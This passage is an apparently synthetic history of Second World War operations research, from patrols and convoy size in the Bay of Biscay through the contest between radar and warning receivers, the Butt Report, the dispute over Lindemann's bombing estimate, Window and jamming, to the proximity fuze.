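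A trial squadron flew much more under Gordon's scheme with the same aircraft and mechanics. But people often work harder for a while after any change in their routine, particularly when someone is watching the results, so a trial in one squadron may exaggerate the lasting gain. The old rule also kept more aircraft ready for emergencies, and a commander who could send out nine under it might have only six under planned flying. Patrols in the Bay of Biscay, off western France, rose from 3,200 hours in August 1942 to 7,000 a year later, but the command was also getting more aircraft, so total flying hours don't show how much the scheme contributed.

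### How large a convoy should be

Blackett moved to the Admiralty early in 1942, where his group studied convoy size. Many naval officers preferred small convoys because a large one seemed to offer the enemy too many targets at once.

The first argument for large convoys is that the perimeter escorts must guard grows more slowly than the number of ships. If each merchant ship takes up a quarter of a square mile and the escorts form a ring three miles outside the convoy, 40 ships fill a circle with a radius of about 1.8 miles, and the ring is 30 miles around. With 80 ships, the radius is about 2.5 miles and the ring is just under 35 miles around. Doubling the convoy lengthens the ring by only 15 per cent, so seven escorts can guard 80 ships about as closely as six can guard 40.

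Morse and Kimball report that, in the records of past attacks, an attack sank about the same number of ships whether the convoy was large or small. The advantage of large convoys appeared in the percentage of ships lost on the crossing, not in losses per attack. Suppose 240 ships cross the Atlantic, U-boats attack half of the convoys, and each attack sinks four ships. On average, the ships would lose 12 of their number, or 5 per cent, if they sailed in six convoys of 40, but only six, or 2.5 per cent, in three convoys of 80.

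This assumes that a large convoy is no easier to find than a small one, which is nearly true. If a lookout can see the nearest ship from ten miles, he can find a 40-ship convoy when he is 11.8 miles from its centre and an 80-ship convoy when he is 12.5 miles from its centre, a difference of 6 per cent.

Whether losses per attack would have stayed constant is less certain. They stay constant when the attackers run out of time, torpedoes or openings between the escorts before they run out of targets. A group of U-boats large enough to overwhelm the escorts could have sunk more ships in a large convoy than in a small one. Past convoy sizes were also not assigned at random, so the large convoys may have sailed on safer routes or in quieter months. Large convoys could also delay shipping, because ships had to wait for them to assemble and then crowded the ports on arrival. Morse and Kimball say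 the analysts needed to know enough about ports to rule out serious delays.

The Admiralty adopted larger convoys in the spring of 1943, when more escorts, better radar and more air cover were also reaching the Atlantic. Losses fell sharply, but it is impossible to tell from the decline alone how much convoy size contributed.

### The operational sweep rate

The US Navy formed its own group in 1942 under Philip Morse, an MIT physicist, with George Kimball, a chemist from Columbia, as his deputy. The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945) says that one of the group's immediate tasks was to advise commands in the field on how best to use new equipment. The group therefore needed to know whether a new radar was working in battle. The number of U-boats that aircraft sighted was a poor measure of this, because sightings go up when more aircraft fly or more U-boats cross the area,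 even if the radar is getting worse.

Morse and Kimball's remedy was the operational sweep rate:

sweep rate = (contacts × area) ÷ (U-boats present × hours of search)

The result is the area, in square miles, that a searcher who never missed a U-boat would have to cover each hour to make the same number of contacts. Dividing it by the aircraft's speed gives the width of the strip that searcher would sweep.

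Part of the reasoning behind this measure was hard to explain. The geneticist C. H. Waddington, who also worked at Coastal Command, recalled officers who measured a search by hours flown instead of miles. They argued that U-boats surfaced at random, so an airship hovering over one spot would see as many as an aircraft crossing the sea. This was true only for spotting U-boats as they surfaced. Most U-boats that an aircraft could find were already on the surface, and the aircraft found more of them by covering more sea.

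The Bay of Biscay was the best place to apply the measure. U-boats based in occupied France had to cross it to reach the Atlantic, British aircraft had been patrolling it since September 1941, and its searchable area stayed at 130,000 square miles from month to month.

In September 1942, aircraft flew 4,100 hours over the 130,000-square-mile patrol area and sighted 39 U-boats, and Allied intelligence estimated that an average of six were present. The sweep rate was 39 × 130,000 ÷ (6 × 4,100), or 206 square miles an hour. In October they flew the same number of hours but sighted only 18 U-boats, although intelligence now put the average at seven, and the sweep rate fell to 82. At 150 miles an hour, the strip that each aircraft effectively swept had narrowed from 1.4 miles to about half a mile.

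At September's rate the crews should have made about 45 sightings in October, 27 more than they did. Chance alone would often account for a difference of six or seven, but not 27. The days were also getting shorter, and McCue fitted the sweep rate to the hours of daylight to test how much this mattered. His formula lowers the rate by 16 for each hour lost. The Bay loses about an hour and a half of daylight between the middle of September and the middle of October, which would explain a drop of about 25 out of 124, so something else had also changed.

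McCue later repeated the calculation with the number of U-boats recorded in the war diary of Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, and found a larger fall, from 213 to 61. By these records, 70 U-boats crossed the Bay in September, with an average of 0.56 sightings per crossing, and 87 crossed in October, with an average of 0.21. If sightings fell on U-boats at random, the chance of a U-boat being seen at least once during a crossing dropped from 1 − e^(−0.56), or 43 per cent, in September to 19 per cent in October.

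The table gives the sweep rate in selected months, calculated from McCue's data and the German count of U-boats.

| Month | Sightings | Hours flown | Average U-boats present | Sweep rate (square miles an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | 26 | 2,600 | 5.2 | 249 |
| September 1942 | 39 | 4,100 | 5.8 | 213 |
| October 1942 | 18 | 4,100 | 9.4 | 61 |
| January 1943 | 10 | 3,130 | 6.8 | 61 |
| May 1943 | 98 | 5,350 | 11.4 | 210 |
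| August 1943 | 7 | 7,000 | 5.5 | 24 |
| December 1943 | 15 | 6,000 | 8.9 | 36 |

The accuracy of the sweep rate depended on the estimate of U-boats present, which wartime analysts had to take from intelligence. In July 1943 they thought an average of five were in the Bay of Biscay when there were ten, because U-boats had begun to cross more slowly underwater, so their sweep rate for that month was about twice the true one. A falling rate could alert analysts to a change, but it could not show whether the enemy had a new device, had changed tactics or had become more careful.

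### The Leigh Light and Metox

By December 1941 U-boats were surfacing in the Bay of Biscay only at night. Coastal Command's main radar for finding ships and submarines in 1942, ASV Mark II, worked on a wavelength of about 1.5 metres and could in principle detect a U-boat ten miles away. But in the last mile or so the U-boat's echo became hard to tell from those of the waves and arrived before the set had finished switching from transmitting to receiving, so the radar lost the target and, at night, the crew had nothing to aim at.

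Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh heard of the problem in the autumn of 1940 and, working outside official channels, built a powerful searchlight for the underside of a Wellington bomber. Radar would guide the aircraft close, and the searchlight would light up the U-boat for the final approach. Leigh's prototype worked in trials against a British submarine, but the authorities preferred a larger light in the aircraft's nose, which tended to dazzle the crew. Air Chief Marshal Philip Joubert also turned Leigh down, but decided two months later that he had been wrong and in August 1941 let Leigh prepare the light for production. Aircraft carrying it officially began night patrols in the Bay in June 1942, although the sighting figures suggest that some may have started in May. The light took about ten months to go from approval to service, as long as it had taken to invent and get approved.

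Within months, Germany adapted an existing French receiver, named Metox after one of its makers, to detect the radar and fitted it to U-boats. German forces already knew the wavelength because they had taken a Mark II set from a bomber that crashed in Tunisia that spring. McCue estimates that Metox could detect the radar from about 15 miles away, while in practice the radar detected a U-boat from about five. An aircraft flying at 150 miles an hour takes four minutes to cover the ten miles in between, which gave a U-boat ample time to dive.

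McCue dates Metox's entry into service to September 1942 in his text and to July in his list of events. September fits better, because the sweep rate was still high that month and collapsed in October. Most U-boats had the receiver by December, and those without it could cross in a group with one that did. Some Allied analysts doubted that Metox had caused the collapse, because it did little good outside the Bay. They suggested that U-boat crews had first overreacted to the Leigh Light by surfacing in daylight, then gained enough confidence from Metox to resume surfacing at night. Either way, Metox contributed to the collapse.

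### Ten centimetres

Metox could not detect 10 cm radar, which the Allies were already developing before U-boats carried the receiver. The MIT laboratory's experimental set found surfaced submarines on a test flight in March 1941. Britain's 10 cm search radar, ASV Mark III, reached the Bay in February 1943 and finished replacing the older sets there in April. It was closely related to H2S, the radar bombers used to see the ground.

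McCue estimates that in service the new radar detected a surfaced U-boat from about five miles, the same distance as the old one. Its main advantage was that the Germans could not tell when it was being used against them. The sweep rate rose from 61 in January to 94 in February and 210 in May.

Radar caused only part of this rise. In April Dönitz ordered U-boats to stay submerged at night, cross on the surface by day and fight off aircraft with their guns. In June he told them to cross in groups of three to five. He had concluded that aircraft would find the U-boats anyway and hoped the boats could defend themselves, but they were easy to see in daylight and their guns were too weak. British aircraft began to fly in loose formation so that whichever found a group could summon the others.

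From June 1942 to January 1943, aircrews in the Bay of Biscay made 183 sightings and sank four U-boats. From February to July 1943, they made 365 sightings and sank 27. Sightings doubled, while the share that led to a sinking more than tripled, from about 2 to 7 per cent. Better depth charges and aiming accounted for part of that increase, as did U-boats staying on the surface to fight.

Some British officers had argued that anti-submarine patrols should get the new 10 cm radar before bombers did, partly because the enemy was less likely to recover a set from the sea. The Luftwaffe captured one almost at once, when a British bomber crashed near Rotterdam in early 1943, and German engineers called it the Rotterdam Gerät. But the German navy took about six months to connect the captured set with its losses in the Bay of Biscay. Morse and Kimball blamed a "criminal lack of liaison" between the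 technical staffs of the German air force and navy. Germany had also done little centimetric research, so it had few people ready to recognize the threat or build a receiver to detect the radar.

Meanwhile the German navy acted on wrong explanations of how aircraft were finding U-boats. One was that British aircraft were detecting the U-boats' heat. British intelligence learned of this theory and planted false evidence for it, and the paints that Germany developed to hide the heat made U-boats easier to detect by radar. Another was that aircraft were homing on radio waves given off by the U-boats' Metox receivers. German tests showed that an aircraft could pick up these waves from 30 miles away, and a British prisoner falsely claimed that the theory was right. In early August 1943 Dönitz ordered his crews to switch off their Metox sets. Of its two replacements, Wanz gave off much weaker waves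 and Borkum none, but neither could receive 10 cm signals.

The navy had tried a 10 cm receiver, Naxos, in May 1943. McCue also says that the navy did not know about the captured radar until September, which is hard to reconcile with this trial, since whoever ordered Naxos must at least have suspected that the Allies were using such short waves. The first version was so insensitive that it detected nothing, and the Germans took this as evidence that no 10 cm radar was there, without having made sure that the receiver could detect one.

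An improved Naxos reached U-boats in October 1943 and was partly effective. In November a Wellington crashed in France with a Leigh Light and a Mark III radar on board, which ended any remaining doubt. German receivers became fully effective at 10 cm only in April 1944.

### The response lags

The dates above give the following response lags, counted from the first use of each device in the Bay.

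| Device | First use in the Bay | Enemy's answer | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m radar with the Leigh Light | June 1942 | Metox, first sets, September 1942 | 3 months |
| | | Metox on most U-boats, December 1942 | 6 months |
| Metox | September 1942 | 10 cm radar, first aircraft, February 1943 | 5 months |
| | | 10 cm radar throughout, April 1943 | 7 months |
| 10 cm radar | February 1943 | Improved Naxos, October 1943 | 8 months |
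| | | Fully effective receivers, April 1944 | 14 months |

The Allies answered Metox in five months because their 10 cm radar was already well advanced when Metox appeared, so the lag understates how long the radar took to develop. If development had begun only then and had taken as long as it did after the March 1941 flight, the radar would have reached the Bay in August 1944. Germany similarly answered quickly in 1942 because the French receiver already existed. In 1943 Germany had to recognize the threat before it could begin its own receiver, and recognizing it took most of the eight months.

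The Allies countered the improved Naxos without delay. They learned of it in December 1943, but their aircrews had been taking precautions against a 10 cm receiver since before the Germans had one that worked. Some crews kept the radar scanning normally after finding a U-boat, because the steady signal from a beam held on the target would alert the U-boat's crew. Others used an attachment called Vixen, which reduced the radar's power as the aircraft approached. If the power is proportional to the cube of the distance, for example, halving the distance cuts it to an eighth. At constant power, the signal at the U-boat would grow fourfold and the echo at the aircraft sixteenfold. With the reduced power, the signal falls by half, so the aircraft seems to be leaving, while the echo still doubles.

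U-boat captains with a warning receiver also faced a hard choice, because a captain who dived at every faint signal could not charge his batteries. An aircrew lost little by investigating a false contact, since it had to fly the patrol anyway. This difference helps to explain why decoys failed. U-boats released balloons trailing strips of foil that imitated a submarine's echo, but aircraft could easily investigate them.

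The most effective German response to 10 cm radar was to keep U-boats submerged, which did not require knowing the radar's wavelength. In July 1943 Dönitz ordered them to cross the Bay submerged as much as possible, as he had briefly done a year earlier. By mid-August, according to *Episodes & Studies Volume 2*, part of New Zealand's official history of the war, they were crossing almost entirely underwater and staying close to the north-west corner of Spain. The sweep rate fell to 24 that month, lower than it had ever fallen because of Metox, two months before the improved Naxos arrived.

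In early 1944 U-boats began to carry the snorkel, a tube that let them run their diesel engines just below the surface. The 10 cm radar could detect a snorkel only within about a twentieth of a mile, so the contest in the Bay of Biscay between Allied radar and the U-boats' warning receivers largely ended. *Schnorchel U-Boats Operate in British Home Waters*, a chapter of an American wartime history, notes that Allied aircraft had by then forced U-boats to stay mostly submerged.

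### What each step was worth

The sweep rate measures how well aircraft found U-boats, but the campaign's aim was to protect merchant ships, so McCue built a model to estimate how the sweep rate affected merchant ship losses. Each month, the model divides the U-boats into those at sea, those under repair and those sunk, and moves them between these groups at rates based mostly on wartime records. U-boats at sea sink merchant ships, and a higher sweep rate in the Bay removes more U-boats. The model gives about 1,700 merchant ships sunk from January 1942 to January 1944, compared with the actual 1,650. McCue then changed one condition at a time and recalculated the losses.

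| Change to the campaign | Merchant ships sunk, compared with the model's version of events |
|---|---|
| No Bay patrols, but U-boats still submerge | 26 more |
| No Bay patrols, and U-boats cross on the surface | 145 more |
| Effective Naxos from April 1943 | 7 more |
| Maximum submergence throughout | 139 fewer |
| Crossing on the surface throughout, despite the patrols | 115 more |
| Twice the repair capacity in French ports | 156 more |
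| No submarine tankers | 484 fewer |
| Twice as many submarine tankers | 347 more |

The air patrols were valuable mostly because they made U-boats submerge. McCue gives wartime American figures of 42 hours for a crossing made half on the surface and 125 hours for one made almost entirely underwater. A U-boat crossed the Bay twice on each patrol, so submerging used up about 166 more hours, or a week, of its time at sea. A U-boat sank roughly one merchant ship for each month at sea, so the delay meant about a quarter of a ship fewer sunk per patrol.

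Dönitz's most effective way of avoiding aircraft therefore saved Allied ships. The model suggests that he would have done better to let his U-boats cross on the surface and accept the losses, mainly because he had more U-boats than his French ports could repair. One that returned safely might wait months for a berth, so losing it on the way home made little difference to the number at sea. The model leaves out the loss of experienced crews, who would have been harder to replace than the U-boats.

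In the model, the submarine tankers mattered most. Each could refuel about ten U-boats in mid-ocean, letting them stay at sea another month without crossing the Bay. From June 1943 the US Navy used decoded German messages to find the tankers and sink them. McCue concludes that tankers and codebreaking affected the results of the Bay campaign more than radars and receivers did.

In McCue's model, an effective Naxos six months earlier would have let U-boats sink only seven more merchant ships. This is the smallest number in the table and the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a long response lag does great harm. The model's total is already about 50 ships higher than the real one. McCue compares two runs of the model, which removes errors common to both, but seven ships out of 1,700 is still too few to tell from none. The figure also covers only the Bay, and U-boats around the convoys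 needed warning of the escorts' 10 cm radar too. It does suggest that a quicker German response would have gained little in the Bay by 1943, because the tankers were being sunk, the ports were full and few merchant ships still sailed without a convoy.

McCue also found that when either side introduced something new, search results usually moved in its favour at once, then swung back, typically after six to eight weeks. The reversal may have come from a countermeasure, or from crews becoming overconfident or returning to old habits, and he can't tell which with his method. He found that the swings favoured the British, and that after June 1942 the seasonally adjusted sweep rate was nearly always above its level before night radar patrols began. He concludes that a series of temporary advantages can be worth as much as a permanent one. His pattern of swings has only modest support, because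 it rests on two years of monthly data from one stretch of sea.

Flying the patrols took less labor than building the U-boats they sank. McCue estimates that the flying took about 3.4 million man-hours for 44 submarines sunk, or 78,000 each, while a U-boat took between 250,000 and 800,000 man-hours to build. He leaves out the labor of building the aircraft because few crashed on these patrols.

Aircraft could save more merchant ships by escorting threatened convoys than by patrolling the Bay of Biscay. For late 1942, Morse and Kimball calculated that 100 flights saved about 30 ships when escorting convoys known to be under threat, about five when patrolling the Bay, about three when escorting convoys chosen without that knowledge, and about one when bombing U-boat bases. McCue suspects that they used too low a figure for the ships each U-boat sank, and correcting it would double the values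 for the Bay and the bases without changing the ranking. Such calculations became part of the dispute over long-range aircraft, in which Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, objected to moving bombers to the Bay on the basis of a theory.

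## Bombing, jamming and proximity fuzes, 1941–1945

Portal did not want to move bombers because of a theory, but his own force had gone nearly two years without good evidence of what it was hitting. Bomber Command judged its night raids mainly by crews' reports after landing. Some aircraft carried cameras that photographed the ground as the bombs fell. In the summer of 1941 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, had his assistant David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet Secretariat, check the crews' claims against the pictures.

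### The Butt Report

Butt's report, first circulated on 18 August 1941, used 633 photographs to calculate the share of aircraft that came within five miles of the target they claimed to have attacked. Its main findings covered raids in June and July.

| Aircraft recorded as attacking their target | Share within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
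| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, new moon | 1 in 15 |

Five miles was a generous standard, because a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles and a crew could count as successful after bombing farmland. Butt also left out crews who admitted they had not found the target. If a third of the force had turned back or bombed something else, only two aircraft in nine would have come within five miles. With 633 photographs, chance could move the overall figure by about four percentage points either way, too little to affect the conclusion.

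The crews may have been honestly mistaken. At night, a navigator worked out his position from his speed, his compass course and the forecast wind. If the forecast was wrong by 15 miles an hour, after two hours the aircraft was 30 miles from where he thought, and he could easily mistake a town on another river for the target. RAF officers who knew how hard night navigation was were less shocked than the politicians.

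### Finding the target

Bomber Command formed its operational research section the next month. According to the RAF's *Operational Research in the Royal Air Force*, the section studied each new radio aid as it came into service and the Pathfinder Force, whose crews marked targets for the other crews.

The first navigation aid, Gee, came into general use in March 1942. It worked like Loran, with ground stations in England. Five months later, in August, German jamming made it almost useless over Germany.

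Oboe, which followed in December, used two ground stations that each measured their distance to the aircraft. One kept the pilot on an arc passing over the target, and the other signalled him to release at the right point. Oboe was accurate to a few hundred yards, but the earth's curve limited its range to about 250 miles, and a pair of stations could guide only one aircraft at a time. Bomber Command therefore gave it to a few fast Mosquitoes, which dropped coloured flares for the main force to aim at. H2S, the ground-mapping radar, needed no stations in England and had no such limit. But its transmissions revealed the bomber's position, and by September 1943 Germany had a receiver, Naxburg, that could pick up a single aircraft's H2S from 150 miles away, according to a list of electronic measures on the history blog Weapons and Warfare.

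The section also worked on reducing losses. German night fighters operated in boxes. In each box, a ground controller used radar to guide one fighter at a time to a bomber. If each interception took ten minutes, he could attempt 36 while 600 bombers crossed his box over six hours, but only six if they all crossed in one hour. Packing the bombers together therefore cut losses to fighters, but it raised the risk that they would collide or drop bombs on each other. The analysts could weigh these dangers against each other because commanders could count both in lost aircraft.

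### The bombing dispute of 1942

The Air Staff responded to the Butt Report by choosing targets that crews could hit, rather than by bombing less. In a directive of 14 February 1942, it ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, which in practice meant attacking the built-up areas of cities.

On 30 March Lindemann sent Churchill a calculation in support of the policy. Surveys of bombed British towns suggested that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber would fly about 14 sorties in its life and carry three tons on each, or roughly 40 tons in total. Factories would deliver 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their total load, 200,000 tons, fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, which had 22 million inhabitants, it would be enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless.

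The calculation had support in the Air Ministry. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, compared Lindemann's tonnage with a separate estimate by Arthur Tedder, a senior RAF commander, found little difference, and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough for decisive damage. This agreement strengthens the case for Lindemann's figure only if the two estimates started from different assumptions.

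Tizard and Blackett disputed Lindemann's assumptions. Tizard thought 7,000 bombers likelier than 10,000, and he doubted that more than a quarter of the bombs would land on the towns until better navigation aids arrived. Those two corrections reduce Lindemann's 200,000 tons to 70,000. Blackett pointed out that Lindemann had counted every bomber built by mid-1943 as if it had already flown all its sorties. If the bombers had flown only half of them by then, the total falls to 35,000 tons. Tizard thought Lindemann's estimate was about five times too high, and Blackett about six. Bomber Command dropped some 45,000 tons on all targets in 1942, so the critics were much closer.

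Lindemann replied that he had only meant to show Churchill that bombing could do a great deal of damage. The policy did not change. Ministers had few other ways to hurt Germany in 1942, the Soviet Union was demanding action, and the directive was already six weeks old when Lindemann wrote to Churchill. His figures helped a man argue for something he and others already wanted, much as Larnder's graphs had helped Dowding in 1940, though Larnder's arithmetic, unlike Lindemann's, was sound.

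Better arithmetic might not have settled the matter. Tizard, who did not oppose bombing in principle, argued that it could not be decisive by mid-1943 on the planned scale, and a supporter of bombing could answer that Britain should therefore build more bombers. The main disagreement was over whether Germans would stop working or fighting if they lost their homes, which nobody had measured. Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, the scientists who had surveyed Hull and Birmingham, found no panic in either town, but this could not show how Germans would react to far heavier raids under a police state. Analysts had done best with questions they could answer by counting, such as how many U-boats were sighted or ships sunk.

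The allocation of aircraft was a question of that kind, but the analysts still lost the argument for a year. Blackett calculated that a long-range Liberator, over its service life of about 30 sorties, would save at least half a dozen merchant ships if it protected Atlantic convoys. If it bombed Berlin, it would drop less than 100 tons and kill perhaps two dozen people. A few dozen long-range Liberators closed the gap in air cover over the mid-Atlantic in the spring of 1943. Transferring that many in 1942 would have weakened Bomber Command only slightly.

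Most later readers learned of the dispute from the losing side, chiefly from Blackett and from Snow, who dramatized it in lectures in the 1960s. Snow's account is also inaccurate. In a passage copied on the website Just Quotes, he wrote that Lindemann promised to destroy half the houses in every German town of more than 50,000 people, but Lindemann had written about making people homeless in 58 towns of more than 100,000.

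### Window

Window was the British code name for strips of paper, with aluminium foil on one side, that filled radar screens with false echoes. A strip reflects radio waves best when it is about half a wavelength long, because the wave then drives a strong current back and forth along it, as in an aerial. Germany's Würzburg radar, which guided guns and night fighters, used a wavelength of about 53 cm, so strips a little under a foot long worked well against it.

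A tumbling strip of the right length reflects, on average, about as much energy as a surface with an area of 0.15 times the wavelength squared. At a wavelength of 53 cm, that area is 0.04 square metres. A bundle of 2,200 strips, about the number the RAF used, reflects like a surface of some 90 square metres, roughly the same as a heavy bomber. If 700 bombers each drop one bundle a minute and each cloud lasts 15 minutes, the radar operators face more than 10,000 echoes, of which 700 are aircraft.

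National Geographic's *The bombing of Hamburg foreshadowed the horrors of Hiroshima* credits the invention of the radar-jamming strips to Joan Curran, a British physicist. She tested them in 1942, although others had proposed the idea earlier. Germany had them too. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that both countries held the strips back because each thought the enemy would copy them and use them to blind the radar of the country that had used them first.

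In Britain the argument reached the War Cabinet. According to the blog The History Man at Large (2011), Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, wanted Window to protect his crews, while Sholto Douglas of Fighter Command objected, and ministers first decided the risk was too great. By the spring of 1943 most German bombers were fighting over the Soviet Union, and far more British bombers were flying to Germany than a year before. In May a German night fighter landed in Britain, and scientists examined its Lichtenstein radar and confirmed that Window would affect it. Ministers approved the use of Window on 15 July.

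It can make sense to delay using a device that the enemy will soon counter, because it will save more aircraft when more sorties are being flown. If Window cut the loss rate by three percentage points for three months before Germany countered it, it would save 270 aircraft at 3,000 sorties a month and 540 at 6,000. But waiting would mean losing the 270 crews that Window could have saved in 1942, and it also gave Germany time to think of Window for itself and prepare.

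After the war Josef Kammhuber, who had built up the German night-fighter force, said that the timing of Window was exactly right. Weapons and Warfare quotes his view that German industry could have produced many radar sets immune to Window a year earlier, but that by July 1943 the V-2 rocket and other programmes had filled its capacity. Kammhuber lost his command that autumn, so he had reason to blame the factories.

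Bomber Command first used Window on Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. RallyPoint's *Operation Gomorrah is launched* gives losses of 12 aircraft out of 791, or 1.5 per cent. The loss rate on earlier raids on the city was about 6 per cent, which would have meant 47 aircraft. Over ten days and nights beginning with that raid, the command flew 4,307 night sorties and lost 130 aircraft, or 3 per cent, though some of those sorties were easy. The raids killed between 35,000 and 40,000 people in Hamburg, most of them in a firestorm on 27 July.

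The German fighters adapted quickly because they stopped relying on the radar that Window had jammed. Since early July, single-engined fighters had been testing a method of hunting by eye over the target, using fires and searchlights to see the bombers. Weapons and Warfare notes that the same crude method had failed over Britain in 1917 and 1940, but over Germany there were more bombers to find and much more light. Controllers also stopped steering one fighter to one bomber. According to Harris, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, they broadcast a running commentary on the whole bomber stream and let many fighters join it. On 17 August, 24 days after the first use of Window, Bomber Command lost 40 of 596 aircraft attacking the rocket research station at Peenemünde, where bright moonlight helped the fighters.

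The RAF jammed the radio because the commentary depended on it. Weapons and Warfare gives the order in which the measures appeared in 1943, but it is an enthusiast's list, accurate at best to the month.

| Month | Side | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| June | British | Serrate, a receiver that let British night fighters home on Lichtenstein radar |
| July | British | Window |
| August | British | Special Tinsel, which jammed the new German fighter-control transmitters |
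| September | German | Naxburg, which tracked bombers by their H2S |
| October | British | Airborne Cigar, which jammed fighters' VHF radios from a bomber |
| October | British | Corona, false instructions to German fighter pilots |
| October | German | SN-2, a night-fighter radar that Window did not affect |
| November | German | Würzlaus, which helped a Würzburg tell moving bombers from drifting foil |

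Window did not jam SN-2, which worked on a wavelength of more than three metres and so required strips over five feet long. The German night-fighter force received its first sets three months after Window was first used, but did not have many until early 1944. Britain took longer to respond, learning how to jam SN-2 only in July 1944, when a navigator's error led a German crew to land in Suffolk with a set on board. In the nine months between the first sets and that landing, Bomber Command fought its costliest battles, including the raid on Nuremberg on 30 March 1944, in which it lost 95 of 795 aircraft.

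Würzlaus used the Doppler effect. An echo from an object moving towards the radar comes back at a slightly higher frequency, and the shift is twice the speed divided by the wavelength. For a bomber approaching at 100 metres a second and a 53 cm wave, this is about 380 cycles a second, which an operator could hear as a tone. Foil drifting with the wind produced almost no shift. The method worked only under good conditions and failed against a bomber flying across the beam.

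### The Radio Research Laboratory

In the United States, the NDRC set up a laboratory devoted to jamming, the Radio Research Laboratory, early in 1942 under Frederick Terman, a radio engineer from Stanford, and moved it to Harvard that summer. It grew to about 800 people and stayed separate from the Rad Lab across Cambridge, partly because its staff studied how to defeat the kind of equipment the Rad Lab was building.

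The laboratory's main jammer, Carpet, protected American day bombers from the Würzburg radars that aimed German guns. The Eighth Air Force began using it in October 1943. Carpet broadcast noise on the radar's frequency. The noise weakens with the square of the distance and the radar echo with the fourth power, so the noise drowns out the echo until the bomber gets close enough for the echo to show through. Making the jammer four times as powerful only halves the distance at which the echo appears, so a small set on each aircraft could not hide it all the way to the target. But the bombers flew in formation, and each aircraft's jammer helped to cover the others. Crews tuned their sets to slightly different frequencies so that a radar operator could not escape the noise by changing his own frequency.

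Terman's staff also improved Window, which Americans called chaff. The astronomer Fred Whipple found that a strip's echo depends on its length and hardly at all on its width, so much narrower strips gave more echoes for the same weight of metal. The laboratory developed machines to cut them.

Its biggest jammer, Tuba, was less useful. Tuba was a very powerful ground transmitter in England, intended to blind the Lichtenstein radars of German fighters chasing bombers home. By the time it was working in 1944, about a year after the engineers took on the problem, the Luftwaffe had largely replaced Lichtenstein with SN-2.

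### The proximity fuze

An anti-aircraft gunner firing ordinary shells had to predict when each shell would reach the target and set its clockwork fuze to match. At 700 yards a second, an error of a tenth of a second made the shell burst 70 yards too early or too late. William Butement, who worked for the British Army, and his colleagues proposed putting a small radio set in the shell to detect the aircraft. Britain did not yet have a working version when the Tizard Mission described the idea to the Americans in September 1940.

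The US Navy had already asked the NDRC for such a fuze. On 24 August Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution, took charge of the search as head of Section T, named after his surname's initial. The mission brought British designs, but the section also tried its own. According to the Naval Historical Center, it worked on both a photoelectric fuze, which seemed simpler but could detect aircraft only by day, and a radio fuze, which was expected to work at all hours. It dropped the photoelectric version once the radio fuze had been shown to work.

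The radio fuze transmitted a continuous wave, using the shell's body as part of the aerial, and a nearby aircraft reflected some of it back. Each time the distance between shell and aircraft shrank by half a wavelength, the reflected wave strengthened and weakened the current in the transmitter once. With a wavelength of two metres and a closing speed of 600 metres a second, this happened 600 times a second. An amplifier picked out ripples of about this frequency, and when they grew strong enough, an electronic switch discharged a capacitor, which set off the detonator.

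The circuit needed several glass vacuum tubes, which had to survive being fired from a gun at up to 20,000 times the acceleration of gravity. At that acceleration, a tube part weighing one gram presses on its support with the weight of 20 kilograms. The shell also spins more than 200 times a second. Section T started with the tiny tubes made for hearing aids, shortened and braced their parts, cushioned the tubes in rubber and wax, and fired batch after batch from guns to see what broke. The battery was another weakness. Later fuzes carried its liquid in a glass capsule that shattered on firing, and the shell's spin threw the liquid between the plates. The spin also closed a safety switch, but only after the shell was well clear of the gun.

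A complete proximity fuze worked at the end of a test shot in September 1941. Tuve's section had a production contract by January 1942, and on 5 January 1943 the cruiser USS Helena used a proximity-fuzed shell to shoot down a Japanese aircraft near Guadalcanal. The fuze had reached combat 29 months after Tuve began work, compared with 39 months for the SCR-584 radar. The US Navy had first priority for the fuzes, followed, according to the NavWeaps site, by the Royal Navy, the US Army and the British Army.

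Carnegie Science counts 22 million fuzes made by 112 companies by the end of the war. The largest producer, Crosley in Cincinnati, made 5,205,913, according to NavWeaps. Lewis Crosley, who ran its manufacturing, recalled a peak of 16,500 a day. Section T's staff inspected plants, and Defense Media Network reports that they shut several down when components were not good enough.

Winfield Salisbury, who had tested whether an enemy could jam the SCR-584, also tried to jam the fuze, although Tuve insisted it was impossible. According to a caption to WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo*, within two weeks Salisbury had a transmitter that burst the shells about 4,000 feet from the target instead of 40. Bush kept this result more secret than the fuze itself, because he thought the services would refuse to use a weapon they knew an enemy could defeat so easily. The story is plausible, since a fuze that detonates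 when it detects a ripple will also respond to a ripple from an enemy transmitter. If it is true, the Allies relied on Germany never recovering a fuze and understanding it.

The Allied chiefs at first allowed the proximity fuze to be used only where a dud would fall into the sea, so that Germany could not recover and copy it. Germany could have made better use of the fuze than the Allies, because American bombers flew by day in tight formations within reach of thousands of German guns. General Earle Partridge, who commanded a bomber division, recalled that a German flak shell with a proximity fuze worried him more than a German air-dropped bomb with one. The chiefs lifted the ban late in 1944, and in December gunners used the fuze against German troops in the Ardennes, bursting shells above men in the open or in trenches. The Germans may have captured some fuzes there. Flight Journal quotes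 an intelligence estimate from February 1945 that they would need at least six months to produce a copy. The war in Europe ended less than three months later.

### Guns against the flying bomb

The Allies had an earlier chance to show the fuze's value against Germany, over the English Channel. The first V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless jets carrying nearly a ton of explosive, landed in England on 13 June 1944, and within days Germany was launching about 100 a day at London. Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded the fighters and controlled the guns, wrote in The London Gazette that this "intermittent drizzle of malignant robots" seemed harder to bear than the Blitz.

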